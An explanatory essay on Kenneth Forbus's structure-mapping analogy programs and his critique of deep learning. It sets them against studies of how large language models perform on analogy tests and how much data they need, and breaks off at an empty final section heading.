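# Kenneth Forbus on what deep learning lacks compared with human reasoning

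## Forbus and the analogy programs behind his critique

Kenneth Forbus is a computer scientist at Northwestern University. For four decades he has built programs that reason by analogy and that describe the physical world with terms like "hotter" and "rising" instead of the numbers an engineer would use. He is also a persistent critic of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights on large amounts of data. He claims that such networks do not explain how people think, and that there are tasks they cannot do, or can do only with far more data than a person ever sees. He argues the first claim at greater length. The two are easy to confuse, but evidence for the first does not settle the second.

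Forbus works in both AI and psychology. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Faculty Directory*, he received his doctorate from MIT in 1984, is a professor of computer science and education, has chaired the Cognitive Science Society and was the first winner of the Herbert A. Simon Prize for Advances in Cognitive Systems. His central program is the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which dates from 1986. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (1989), by Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, presents it as a tool kit for building matching programs that fit a theory of analogy by Dedre Gentner, the psychologist among the three. When Forbus criticizes deep learning, he is comparing it with SME and the programs he later built on it.

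### Gentner's theory of analogy

In 1983, Gentner proposed structure mapping, the theory that people understand an analogy by aligning the relations in two cases. This alignment determines which things in one case correspond to which things in the other. The better-known case is called the base, and the other is called the target. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give the example of Fido chasing Fluffy and Fluffy chasing Squeaky. Aligning the two chases matches Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky.

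Three constraints govern the pairing. One-to-one correspondence means that an item in one case can pair with only one item in the other. Fluffy therefore cannot pair with Fluffy, even though they match perfectly, because the Fluffy being chased is already paired with Squeaky. Parallel connectivity means that when two statements correspond, the items in the same roles must also correspond, chaser to chaser and chased to chased. Systematicity means that people favour mappings in which higher-order relations (relations between other relations, such as one fact causing another) connect the matched facts, over mappings made up of separate resemblances.

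Gentner treats some relations as the same even when they are worded differently. "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" use different verbs, but both are cases of pursuing, so they match at that more general level.

Alignment is useful when it suggests something new. If Fluffy hid from Fido, perhaps Squeaky hid from Fluffy. Gentner and Forbus call such a conclusion a candidate inference, because the analogy does not guarantee it and someone still has to check it.

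### Water flow and heat flow

SME does this with relational representations, which are symbolic descriptions of how things are related. Its standard example explains heat flow by comparing it to water flow. Water flows from a large beaker through a pipe into a small vial, and heat flows from warm coffee along a metal bar into an ice cube. In plain words, the program receives the following:

| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
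|---|---|
| The pressure in the beaker is greater than in the vial | The temperature of the coffee is greater than that of the ice cube |
| Water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe | Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar |
| The pressure difference causes the flow | (nothing) |
| The beaker's diameter is greater than the vial's | (nothing) |
| The water is a liquid | The coffee is a liquid |

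SME begins with local matches, a stage Gentner and Forbus call a "structurally blind free-for-all". It pairs any two statements that use the same relation or attribute. "Greater than" matches twice, since the pressure comparison and the diameter comparison can each pair with the temperature comparison. Flow matches flow, and liquid matches liquid. By parallel connectivity, each match also pairs the arguments of its statements, so pressure pairs with temperature, beaker with coffee, and water with heat. But the liquid match also pairs water with coffee, and the result is full of such contradictions.

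SME next gathers the matches into clusters, called kernels, each of which must be internally consistent. Water cannot match both heat and coffee, so the flow match and the liquid match go into separate clusters. Temperature cannot match both pressure and diameter, so those matches are separated too. SME then scores each cluster, and a deep one, with relations that connect other relations, scores higher than a shallow one with the same number of statements. Taken alone, diameter fits the temperature comparison exactly as well as pressure does, but nothing in the base connects the beaker's diameter to the flow. Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, point out that mapping diameter to temperature is logically consistent but blocks any inference about cause, and so may score lower.

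Finally SME merges clusters, starting from the best one and adding any that do not contradict it. In this example no other cluster fits. The finished mapping pairs beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, pipe with bar, and pressure with temperature. One statement in the base belongs to this system and has no partner in the target: the pressure difference causes the flow. SME swaps in the paired items and produces

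CAUSE(GREATER(TEMP(coffee), TEMP(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar))

or, in English, the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. The description of the coffee and the ice cube did not contain that. Whether it is true is a matter for other processes outside SME.

The example is small, and whoever wrote the descriptions made the analogy much easier to find. They used the same symbol for flow on both sides, and the only irrelevant fact they included about the coffee is that it is a liquid. Researchers hand-coded most of SME's early inputs, but Gentner and Forbus report that for the past two decades other programs, for language, vision or reasoning, have computed most of its inputs. That weakens the objection that SME depends on human preparation but doesn't remove it, since people also designed much of the vocabulary those programs use.

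Some evidence suggests that people, too, align first and infer afterwards. In a 2011 experiment that Gentner and Forbus describe, Wolff and Gentner showed people metaphors like "Some salesmen are bulldozers" and their reversals. With a deadline of 500 milliseconds, people rated the originals and reversals equally comprehensible, though they already rejected scrambled sentences. At 1,600 milliseconds they strongly preferred the originals. If people began by taking a pattern from "bulldozers" and applying it to "salesmen", direction should have mattered even at 500 milliseconds.

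### What the matching costs

Aligning two large descriptions is a graph-matching problem, and the time needed to solve such problems exactly generally grows exponentially with the size of the input. The original SME constructed every consistent interpretation of an analogy. In *Making SME greedy and pragmatic*, Forbus and Oblinger judged this inefficient and psychologically implausible, and replaced it with a greedy merge that starts with the best cluster and keeps adding the best remaining one that fits, without revisiting earlier choices. The running time is now O(n² log n), where n is the size of the descriptions, so doubling their size makes matching take somewhat more than four times as long. The faster method does not guarantee the best match, but SME compensates a little by restarting from other clusters and returning up to three mappings.

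Weitekamp and MacLellan, who work at Georgia Tech, measured the loss by comparing their own algorithm with the current SME on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from SME's own corpus. Their algorithm was 5 to 15 times faster and about 50% better at finding mappings in large nested descriptions.

They also object to the way SME rewards depth. SME builds a cluster only where everything beneath the top relation matches. Given 4x + 1 = 3² and 4x + 1 = 9, it aligns the left-hand sides and discards the rest, because the 3 and the 2 have no counterparts in the 9. It therefore does not detect that only the right-hand side has changed. The Georgia Tech program gives no bonus for depth but still tends to find deep systems, since they contain more overlap. Both sides accept that analogies align relations, and the dispute concerns Forbus's engineering more than Gentner's theory.

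### Finding old cases and forming concepts

SME compares two cases it is given. Usually the relevant case must first be found in memory, so Forbus, Gentner and Keith Law built MAC/FAC in 1995 to find it. The name stands for "many are called but few are chosen". Forbus and Hinrichs describe its two passes in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2017). The first pass requires little computation. It uses a vector, or list of numbers, that the program derives from each structured description. The program multiplies the vectors for the present case and a stored case entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product) to roughly estimate how SME would score the pair. In the second pass, SME compares the full description of the present case with that of the best candidate, and with up to two more if their scores are close.

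Because its first pass ignores structure, the model retrieves cases with similar surface content more readily than cases that share only a pattern of relations. People have the same weakness, and Gentner and Forbus count the resemblance in the model's favour. So Forbus is content to use vectors as a filter, but he disputes that they can represent relations and causes on their own.

SAGE, the sequential analogical generalization engine, learns a concept by comparing examples one at a time and keeping the structure they share. For each concept it maintains a pool of generalizations, plus any examples that have not yet fitted one. When a new example arrives, MAC/FAC retrieves the most similar item from the pool. If the match is close enough, SAGE merges the two, updating a probability for each statement and replacing the specific things that differ with anonymous placeholders. Suppose SAGE has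 merged four cases of water flowing between containers, all with a pressure difference but only one with a glass source. The statement about the pressure difference then has a probability of 1, and the statement about glass has a probability of 0.25. If the match is poor, SAGE stores the example separately in the pool, which allows it to handle outliers and concepts that come in several varieties. To classify something new, SAGE searches the pools for all the candidate concepts together and assigns the label of the pool with the best match.

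In *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) call this arrangement an analogy stack. SME does the matching, MAC/FAC uses SME for its second pass, and SAGE uses both. SME has no built-in knowledge of any subject, so the same program can compare physics problems, sketches or moral dilemmas.

### Describing the world without numbers

The statements about the beaker and the coffee are qualitative representations. They describe continuous quantities like temperature without numbers, by which is greater and which way each is changing. Forbus published a theory of these representations, called qualitative process theory, in 1984, and this work is the older half of his research.

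Northwestern Engineering's *Approaching AI with Common Sense in Mind* (2019) uses the example of a water pipe on a cold winter day. In qualitative terms, the air is colder than the water, so the water's temperature is falling. If it falls below the freezing point, ice forms, the pressure in the pipe rises, and the pipe may burst. This reasoning uses a comparison, a few directions of change and a causal order. It cannot establish when the pipe will burst, or even whether it will, but it gives a homeowner enough reason to check the basement.

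Forbus thinks ordinary physical intuition works by qualitative reasoning. *Evidence from machines that learn and think like people* (Forbus and Gentner, 2017) defends this view against Brenden Lake and colleagues, fellow critics of deep learning whose account of intuitive physics relies on quantitative simulation. Forbus and Hinrichs cite an analysis of fourth-grade science tests in which qualitative reasoning was enough for at least 29% of the questions, and for more when the researchers included spatial and visual descriptions.

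### Companion

Forbus's group has combined these pieces in Companion, a cognitive architecture meant to integrate perception, memory, reasoning, learning and action in a single system. Its two founding hypotheses, according to Forbus and Hinrichs, are that analogical reasoning and learning are central to human cognition, and that qualitative representations are a key building block of human concepts. To solve a textbook physics problem, for instance, a Companion uses MAC/FAC to retrieve a worked solution to an earlier problem and carries the equations over as candidate inferences. It uses qualitative reasoning to decide whether an equation applies, and to turn a phrase like "at the top of its trajectory" into a velocity of zero. A Companion also runs an information kiosk in Northwestern's computer science department.

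Companion starts with knowledge from Cyc, a very large store of symbolic knowledge, and additions by Forbus's group. Its knowledge is still far from a human range. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina put the lower bound for a human range at roughly 2 million SAGE pools built from 45 million examples, and Forbus and Hinrichs list reaching such a scale among their open problems. They also concede that Companions work mostly with simplified English, and that researchers start them up for an experiment and shut them down when it ends.

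### The contrast with a neural network

Engineers train a neural network differently. They feed it an example, measure how far its output is from the one they want, and adjust its weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous body of data. Training leaves only the weights, and when the network processes a case it produces a distributed representation, a set of numbers with no separately readable parts. Forbus, in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective* (2021), describes "massive sets of numbers that typically do not have any clear interpretation". On his account, nobody can inspect such a network and find the statement that a temperature difference causes heat to flow, whereas in SME's output that statement is a line of text. He adds that deep learning needs its training data all at once, whereas people, like SAGE, learn incrementally.

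Forbus has made the critique in five main texts. He makes the argument about relations mainly in the two from 2017, while in the 2021 chapter he names brittleness, data efficiency and explainability as limitations.

- 2017: Forbus and colleagues argue, in a journal article, that symbolic relational representations are essential for explaining human thought and that distributed representations are not sufficient.
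- November 2017: Forbus and Gentner, in their reply to Lake and colleagues, agree that deep learning systems are highly brittle and need vastly more examples than people do, and put analogy at the centre of human cognition.
- 2021: Forbus, in a chapter for the OECD, ranks deep learning as one of three revolutions under way in AI, beside knowledge graphs and reasoning, and sets out its three limitations.
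- May 2024: In Forbus's *Rebalancing Our AI Portfolio* (2024), slides for a panel of the US National Science Board, he asks for more investment in systems that learn from human-sized experience and whose models people can inspect.
- December 2025: Gentner and Forbus contrast analogical learning, which they call incremental, data-efficient and inspectable, with deep learning, and leave open whether generative AI can handle analogy without a symbolic partner.

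## Why he thinks vectors of numbers cannot carry relations and causes

Forbus sets out his case against distributed representations most fully in the 2017 journal article with Chen Liang and Irina Rabkina. Forbus and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Analogy and similarity are central to human cognition.
2. People draw analogies by structure mapping, which works on relations, including relations between relations.
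3. Relational representations are therefore necessary to explain human cognition.

The conclusion is about explaining how people reason, so it might still be true even if a network could solve every analogy problem, as long as it solved them differently from how people do. Forbus comes closer to a claim about what networks can do when he discusses scale.

### The evidence for each step

To support the first premise, Forbus and Gentner cite studies of people at work. Physicists facing an unfamiliar problem spontaneously compared it to systems they knew, and frequent use of analogy was a major determinant of success in microbiology laboratories. People also draw inferences from similar situations without noticing. These findings show that analogy is common and useful, but not that it is central, because the studies don't measure how much thinking happens without it.

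The second premise has better support, because the experiments test structure mapping against the rival idea that people compare feature vectors, which are lists of numbers where each number stands for one property of an example. Forbus and colleagues point to a 2012 study by Sagi, Gentner and Lovett, which found that people are quicker to notice that two things differ when the things are very unlike, but quicker to name a difference when they are similar. For example, it is easy to say how a canoe differs from a rowing boat (one has a paddle, the other oars) but hard to say how it differs from a sandwich. If people subtracted one list of properties from another, the sandwich should be the easier case, since it offers far more differences. Alignment explains the result, because the paddle and the oars play corresponding roles, which leads people to compare them.

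The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker, because such experiments show that people's judgments respect relational structure but not how the brain stores it. A network might encode who chased whom in a pattern of activity with no separately readable symbol for "chase". Forbus and colleagues first say that relational representations "are necessary", but after reviewing the psychology they write that such representations "may be necessary". They also observe that some researchers who start without symbols end up building networks that implement them. This supports the claim that thought needs relational structure, but counts against the claim that a model must have explicit symbols from the start.

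Others accept much of Forbus's picture of thought but not his conclusion. In *Theories or fragments?*, a 2017 commentary, Chater and Oaksford compare human knowledge to case law, in which judges decide each new case by ingenious links to precedents. This is close to Forbus's view of reasoning from stored examples, but they consider it compatible with neural networks. *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* (2017) goes further by objecting to any commitment to compositional representations (descriptions assembled from reusable parts). It explores how a deep network could learn to build on what it already knows.

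### Raven's matrices

Forbus responds to such proposals by arguing that relational models already work. His best-known example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which each problem is a grid of figures with one missing. His group's program for understanding sketches, CogSketch, breaks the shapes into edges and works out relations such as "above" and "inside". SME, the matching program, then compares the figures in the grid to find the pattern. If a comparison goes badly, CogSketch can redescribe the figures and try again.

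Forbus and colleagues put the model in the 75th percentile on the standard version of the test, better than most American adults. Writing in 2025, Gentner and Forbus put it in the 61st. Both articles cite the same 2017 study by Andrew Lovett and Forbus, and neither explains the difference.

The percentile is evidence of capability, but the timing data matter more for the claim about human thought. The model predicted which Raven's problems would take people longer, and laboratory experiments confirmed the predictions. On a related task, geometric analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", a CogSketch model accounted for over 76% of the variation in people's reaction times (measured by R²). Forbus and colleagues contrast this with a 2011 model of Raven's built from simulated neurons, which required users to hand-code the images and the correspondences between them and came with no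 results on actual Raven's problems.

So relational representations are enough to do well on this test in a somewhat human way. Showing that they are necessary would take a different kind of evidence, which Forbus looks for in the problem of scale.

### How large would the vector have to be?

If a simple feature vector has one entry for Fido, one for Fluffy and one for chasing, "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Fido" produce the same numbers. Adding a separate entry for each possible statement would distinguish them, but the vector would grow very fast.

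The part of the Cyc knowledge base that Forbus's group uses contains over 118,000 attributes, 23,550 binary relations (between two things) and 4,786 ternary relations (among three). The cases are large too. In his group's experiments, the average geometric analogy had 2.5 entities and 16 relations, and the average physics problem had 32 entities and 87 relations. Suppose a vector had a slot for everything that Cyc's vocabulary could state about 32 entities. It would need

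118,000 × 32 + 23,550 × 32² + 4,786 × 32³ ≈ 185 million slots,

nearly all of them empty for any given problem. Forbus and colleagues give a range of hundreds of millions to billions. They accept that distributed representations compress information, so nobody would really build such a vector. Their complaint is that the compressed schemes of the time handled at least ten times fewer relations than Cyc's binary relations alone. Forbus and Gentner were blunter. Simulating people takes 10 to 100 relations per example, they wrote, and distributed representations "have difficulty handling even one or two relations".

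That was a fair description of much work in early 2017. In June of that year, three months after the journal accepted the longer article, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text, using very large amounts of it, and usually trained further to follow instructions. A transformer has no slots for relations. It turns each word or word fragment into a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, then recalculates that vector at each layer using the surrounding words. "Fluffy" therefore gets different numbers when Fluffy is chasing than when Fluffy is being chased. The input can include any relation that English can express, so the size of Cyc's vocabulary is no longer an obstacle.

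The size of individual cases may still be a problem. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a test of analogies between stories in which longer texts lowered people's accuracy slightly and LLMs' accuracy much more, especially GPT-4's.

Forbus also doubted that neural networks could process nested structure, such as a clause within a clause, as quickly as people do. The networks he knew scanned it sequentially, while people understand a one-sentence metaphor within 1.5 seconds. Transformers process all the words of an input in parallel within each layer, though they still produce their answers one piece at a time. The objection no longer holds as an argument about what networks can do. Comparing speeds was never a good way to learn how people think, since a machine can match a person's speed by quite different means.

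His remaining example is DRAMA, a model of analogy that Chris Eliasmith and Paul Thagard published in 2001. It encodes relational structure in vectors, and its supporters called it an existence proof that distributed representations could model high-level thought. Forbus and colleagues reply that DRAMA produces no candidate inferences, the new conclusions that an analogy suggests. In the comparison of water flow and heat flow, such a model could pair pressure with temperature but would never propose that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. All of Forbus's larger models depend on making such inferences, so DRAMA could not replace SME in any of them. This is a serious fault in DRAMA but not in vectors in general, since an LLM that completes an unfinished analogy produces the kind of conclusion DRAMA could not.

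Forbus and colleagues cite a 2015 study of word vectors by Omer Levy and colleagues. It found that systems that had supposedly learned to recognize when "X is a Y" had scored well by learning which words make good values of Y, whatever X was, without learning the relation. The same worry applies to tests of LLMs.

### Causes

Causal links make the counting problem far worse because they are higher-order relations. Adding a slot for every possible causal link between two of those 185 million statements would bring the total to about 34 million billion. He also thinks overall similarity is not enough, because two cases may contain all the same events and differ only in which event caused which.

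Forbus and Gentner disagreed with Brenden Lake and colleagues about how people represent causes. Lake's group held that people understand the physical world with an "intuitive physics engine", something like the simulator in a computer game. On this account, a person judges whether a tower of blocks will fall by running an approximate simulation. Forbus and Gentner shared the group's doubts about deep learning but rejected the idea of a mental simulator. They argued that people know that turning up the stove makes a kettle boil sooner, without knowing any equations for how heat moves.

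They offered two results that they thought would be hard for a simulator to match. Companion, Forbus's cognitive architecture, had learned causal models by reading ordinary text, because a sentence like "temperature depends on heat" translates directly into a qualitative statement. It had also learned intuitive ideas of force from a series of sketches, moving from simple to complex models in the same order as children do.

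Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus raised related objections in the same set of commentaries. To predict that small creatures in a closed steel box will stay inside, a simulator would need their shapes, positions and movements, but anyone can predict this without those details. A simulator is also too good at some problems, such as the gyroscope, which mystifies most people.

The block tower example still supports Lake's group. Whether a particular stack falls depends on how far each block sticks out, so a description limited to "more" and "less" is often not enough to predict the outcome. People may well simulate the blocks and reason qualitatively about the kettle. The dispute is about human cognition and gives no reason to think a network couldn't learn either method.

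### Language models take the tests

The first strong evidence that networks could do analogy came from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, December 2022), which compared GPT-3 with people. One task used letter strings, such as working out what i j k l becomes if a b c d becomes a b c e. Another, the digit matrices, was a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices with numbers in place of figures. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings without training on these particular tasks.

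That result overturned the remark about one or two relations as a claim about capability, but its implications for human reasoning were less clear. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) uses the digit matrices to show how many steps it takes to get from a model's score to a claim about people. One step is converting the pictures into symbols, which only "arguably" preserves what the original problem demands. Critics used to complain that researchers hand-coded SME's inputs, but here researchers encoded the problems for GPT-3, while CogSketch had to work from the shapes.

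In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the problems in ways that should not matter to anyone who understood the relations. They scrambled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols. In the digit matrices, they moved the blank from its usual corner or replaced the digits with other characters. They also tested 18 pairs of analogous stories, varying the order of the answers and rewording the correct one. Several hundred people recruited online did the same problems.

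| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest problems, all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Digit matrices, original | 72% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77% | 48% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, correct answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer listed second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, correct answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

Moving the blank produced the most damaging result. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine trials, so the layout had not confused it. A solver that had worked out how the rows and columns relate could fill any cell, as people did, but GPT-4's method, whatever it was, depended on the blank being in the corner. On the hardest letter strings, the gap between people and GPT-4 shrank because people also did badly, scoring 26% against GPT-4's 20%.

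The stories bear most directly on causes. Gentner and colleagues wrote them for earlier research, to separate causal structure from everything else. Both answers have the same characters and events, which differ from the original story's, but only the correct answer shares the original's pattern of causes. GPT-4 picked the causal match in 31 of 36 trials, and did about as well as people even after rewording. But it favoured whichever answer came first, which people did not, and the stories are old enough that they may have been in its training data. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that vectors can't carry causal relations at all.

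Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered the criticism about scrambled alphabets. Finding the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar order requires counting, which language models were known to do badly, so they let GPT-4 write and run small programs. Without being told to, it used the programs to look up each letter's position. Its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from that of nearly 200 people, and it did significantly worse without the programs. Its errors also resembled human errors, with 46% following a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

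The comparison is flawed because counting was not the only thing that changed. The researchers told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only an answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that their models could generally name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, which makes trouble with counting a less convincing explanation for their errors on the one-step problems. Webb and colleagues concede that people don't write code to count a list. Their result supports the claim that a network can find the relation when an ordinary symbolic program does the counting, but it provides little evidence about how people find it.

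### Could a language model explain human analogy?

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*. They compared 194 people, mostly Brown University undergraduates, with several LLMs on puzzles that link words to symbols. In one, a horse goes with four asterisks, an ant with six exclamation marks and a chicken with two exclamation marks, and the solver must work out what goes with a human. The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols matches the number of legs and an asterisk marks a mammal.

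These puzzles expose a gap in Forbus's own theory. A person knows hundreds of things about horses and has to discover that legs and mammals matter here. Musker and colleagues object that structure mapping largely assumes somebody has already picked out the relevant relations. CogSketch can redescribe shapes, but shapes are a much narrower domain than everything people know about animals.

In a simpler puzzle, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver must say what goes with "oval". On the basic version, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-405B did not differ significantly from people. On the animal puzzles and others like them, the best model did at least as well as people throughout, and better when two properties mattered at once.

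The differences appeared when the experimenters altered the puzzles. Shuffling the rows did not affect people's scores but significantly lowered those of all three models. When the words were random and only the symbols held a pattern, people mostly ignored the words, and their scores fell by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's fell by about 0.6 and Claude 3's by about 0.5, although both could complete the symbol pattern well when no words were present. Musker and colleagues conclude that LLMs may offer a "how-possibly" explanation of human analogy, meaning one way it could work, but are unlikely to offer a "how-actually" explanation of how it does work. These results bear differently on Forbus's two claims, because the models had the capability but their errors suggest a different process from ours.

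All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, which far stronger ones have since replaced. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) suggests that some of the gap remains. It presents 200 puzzles in which coloured grids stand for familiar objects or events, such as rings settling on a column or ice melting where it touches hot water. The solver sees a few examples and must work out the rule. Undergraduates solved the puzzles reliably as a group, though only one in six solved a puzzle based on Kepler's second law. A range of LLMs did worse. Showing the models pictures of the grids helped with puzzles about shape, so some of their difficulty is in seeing the grids rather than in drawing analogies. Where several rules fit the examples, Chen and colleagues count the one most natural to humans as correct, so a model can score low because it reasons differently from people as well as because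 it reasons badly.

LLMs also seem to rely on surface resemblance. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a benchmark of stories on which LLMs did well when the analogous stories also looked alike, and struggled when the similarity was not apparent on the surface. People have a similar weakness when searching memory, as Forbus's retrieval model predicts. But the LLMs had the candidate stories in front of them, and people are thought to align relations well in that situation.

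Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether a network represents a relation or has found a shortcut, so some have examined the network's internal activity. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a "symbolic reasoning circuit" in small language models, a set of components that together carry an abstract rule. To trace it, the experimenters copied a model's internal activity on one prompt into its processing of another that followed a different rule, and measured how far the answer shifted. They applied the method to letter strings as well as to simpler patterns of repetition. The models largely solved "replace the last letter with the next one" after two examples. They did much worse at replacing the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet. One model, Gemma, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged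 last letter correctly.

If the circuit is what it appears to be, it supports Forbus's view that reasoning about relations requires something structured like symbols, but it counts against his view that designers have to build the symbols in, because these networks learned theirs in training. Webb and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether the human brain does anything similar.

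## Data hunger, brittleness and opacity

In the 2021 OECD chapter, Forbus names three limitations in how neural networks behave in use, separate from his argument about relations, which concerns what they can represent. Networks need too much data, small changes to their input can produce wildly different outputs, and it is hard to work out why they make mistakes. These observations describe systems built by 2021, so unlike a theory of human thought, they could become outdated as the systems change.

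### How much data a person gets

Forbus compares data efficiency to fuel efficiency: it is the amount of training data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. His favourite illustration is the board game Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, trained on about 30 million games. For a person who finished one game an hour and played 12 hours a day, that would take

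30,000,000 ÷ 12 ÷ 365 ≈ 6,850 years,

which the chapter gives as about 6,800. AlphaZero, its successor, played 21 million games in training, or close to 4,800 years' worth.

No human champion learned Go by playing 30 million games, so the comparison shows that people learn the game differently. But a computer can play that many games, so the comparison does not show a limit on what networks can do. It also leaves out the openings and tactics that human players inherit from earlier generations. AlphaGo inherited some knowledge too, including hand-made features that encoded basic facts about the game.

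The gap is just as large for language. The 2017 article by Forbus and colleagues cites estimates that children hear between 13 and 45 million words from their families by the age of four. Even at the higher rate, a child would need almost 90 years to hear a billion words, while GPT-3 was trained on many billions.

Babies can learn some things from very few examples. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds "sentences" of three nonsense syllables. Some babies heard the pattern ABA, as in "de di de", and others heard ABB, as in "de di di". The babies heard 16 sentences, three times each. They then heard sentences made from entirely new syllables, and paid attention for longer to those that broke the pattern they had learned.

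Kuehne, Gentner and Forbus (2000), in *Modeling infant learning via symbolic structural alignment*, reproduced this with a forerunner of SAGE, the program that learns concepts by comparing examples. Its input was the order of the syllables and twelve phonetic features for each one. It compared each sentence with the next and kept only what they shared, so the particular sounds gradually dropped out and the pattern remained. After one pass through the 16 sentences, its similarity scores were 0.66 to 0.78 for new sentences in the familiar pattern and 0.33 to 0.49 for new sentences in an unfamiliar one. It still told the two kinds apart when the experimenters corrupted one phonetic feature in every sentence. One rival neural network first needed 50,000 rounds of training on the individual syllables, as well as feedback that the babies never got. Another needed neither, but required about ten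 times as much exposure as the babies.

The analogy program had help, though, from a separate component that marked which syllables in each sentence were the same before learning began. A description that includes the match between the first and third syllables already contains most of the ABA pattern, so the learner only has to discard the other details. Kuehne and colleagues defend this step by citing evidence that infants and other primates notice sameness. The rival network's early training on syllables has a similar defence, because a seven-month-old has already heard seven months of speech.

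### Analogy against neural networks

Forbus's group has also run comparisons on standard machine-learning tests. In *Learning Plausible Inferences from Semantic Web Knowledge by Combining Analogical Generalization*, Liang and Forbus (2015) used a task called link plausibility, in which a program has to tell a true statement (Barack Obama's nationality is American) from a false one (his nationality is Kenyan).

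Their program searches a knowledge base for chains of facts that connect the two items in a statement. For each relation, such as nationality, SAGE merges the facts from ten true examples into a template, and the program then adds facts from ten false ones. It uses statistics to weight each fact by how strongly it counts for or against the conclusion. The rival systems, which turned everything into vectors, trained on all 112,581 training statements from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and all 316,232 from Freebase, a database of general facts.

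With 20 examples per relation, the analogy program scored 75.3% on WordNet, where the best of six rivals scored 78.8%. It scored 85.3% on Freebase, where the best rival scored 87.1%, but no rival beat it on both.

But the program could consult the whole training set while it reasoned. It learned from 20 examples how to use a library of facts, whereas its rivals had to encode the library in their vectors. Forbus and colleagues complain that the rivals "pureed" structured data and then needed far more of it to recover the structure. This explains the result well, but the advantage exists only where somebody has already supplied the structure. The program failed where the library contained no chain of facts to use. On the WordNet relation "similar to", it scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

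Images provide a harder test, because nobody supplies the structure in advance. In *Human-like Sketch Object Recognition via Analogical Learning*, Chen, Rabkina and colleagues (2019) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. CogSketch, the group's sketch-understanding program, traced each digit, divided it into segments and described their shapes and connections. SAGE then learned each digit from those descriptions. The researchers compared this approach with LeNet-5, a neural network from 1998.

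| Program | Training examples per digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 10, seen once | 54.9% |
| Analogy | 100, seen once | 76.2% |
| Analogy | 500, seen once | 85.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1,500, seen 20 times | 98.3% |
| LeNet-5 | 6,000, seen 20 times | 99.2% |

The analogy program learned something useful from ten examples, but its accuracy levelled off after 500 examples, far below the network's. Chen and colleagues also report that LeNet-5 did no better than guessing until it had 1,000 examples of each digit. That is surprisingly bad for a network trained on thousands of images, and it may reflect how they trained it more than any limit of neural networks.

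Chen and colleagues also cite a 2017 program by Dai and Zhou that undermines the case for analogy in particular. It first learned a dictionary of pen strokes and then used a standard statistical classifier, reaching 97% on a set of just 1,000 digits. The analogy program reached 76% with about the same number. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the right representation matters more than thousands of examples. That seems correct, but then their own results may owe more to the representation than to analogical learning.

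Their second test used pictures from children's colouring books, with 19 categories and ten pictures in each. Learning from nine pictures per category, the analogy program got 29.5% right, while LeNet-5 got 5.3%, no better than guessing. In *Hybrid primal sketch* (2025), Forbus, Chen and colleagues report that a later version, which breaks drawings into parts at three levels of detail, reached 37.4%. ResNet50, a larger network that had already been trained on other images, reached 21.1%. On a set of 20,000 sketches in 250 categories, the same version of the analogy program scored 69.9% after one pass through the training data. A deep network had scored 75.4% in 2015 after 80 passes.

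By 2025 the competing models were much stronger. *Hybrid primal sketch* reports a pilot test on 490 food-web diagrams, in which programs had to work out which organism eats which. The Northwestern system uses several small neural networks to find the labels, arrows and pictures, then links them by how close together they are. The test compared it with nine general models that handle both images and text. The F1 scores below combine the share of reported links that were correct with the share of real links that each system found.

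| System | F1 alone | F1 with the Northwestern system's links added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern system | 56.0% | n/a |
| CogVLM 2 | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The Northwestern system beat four of the nine models, although its networks have fewer than a billion parameters (adjustable weights) combined. Adding its output improved every model tested this way, but the best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained only 0.6 points. None of the systems had trained on the food-web task, so the test doesn't show that Forbus's system needs fewer examples. His system is also data-hungry, because one of its networks, Meta's Segment Anything Model, learned to divide up images from more than a billion marked regions.

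### What the example counts leave out

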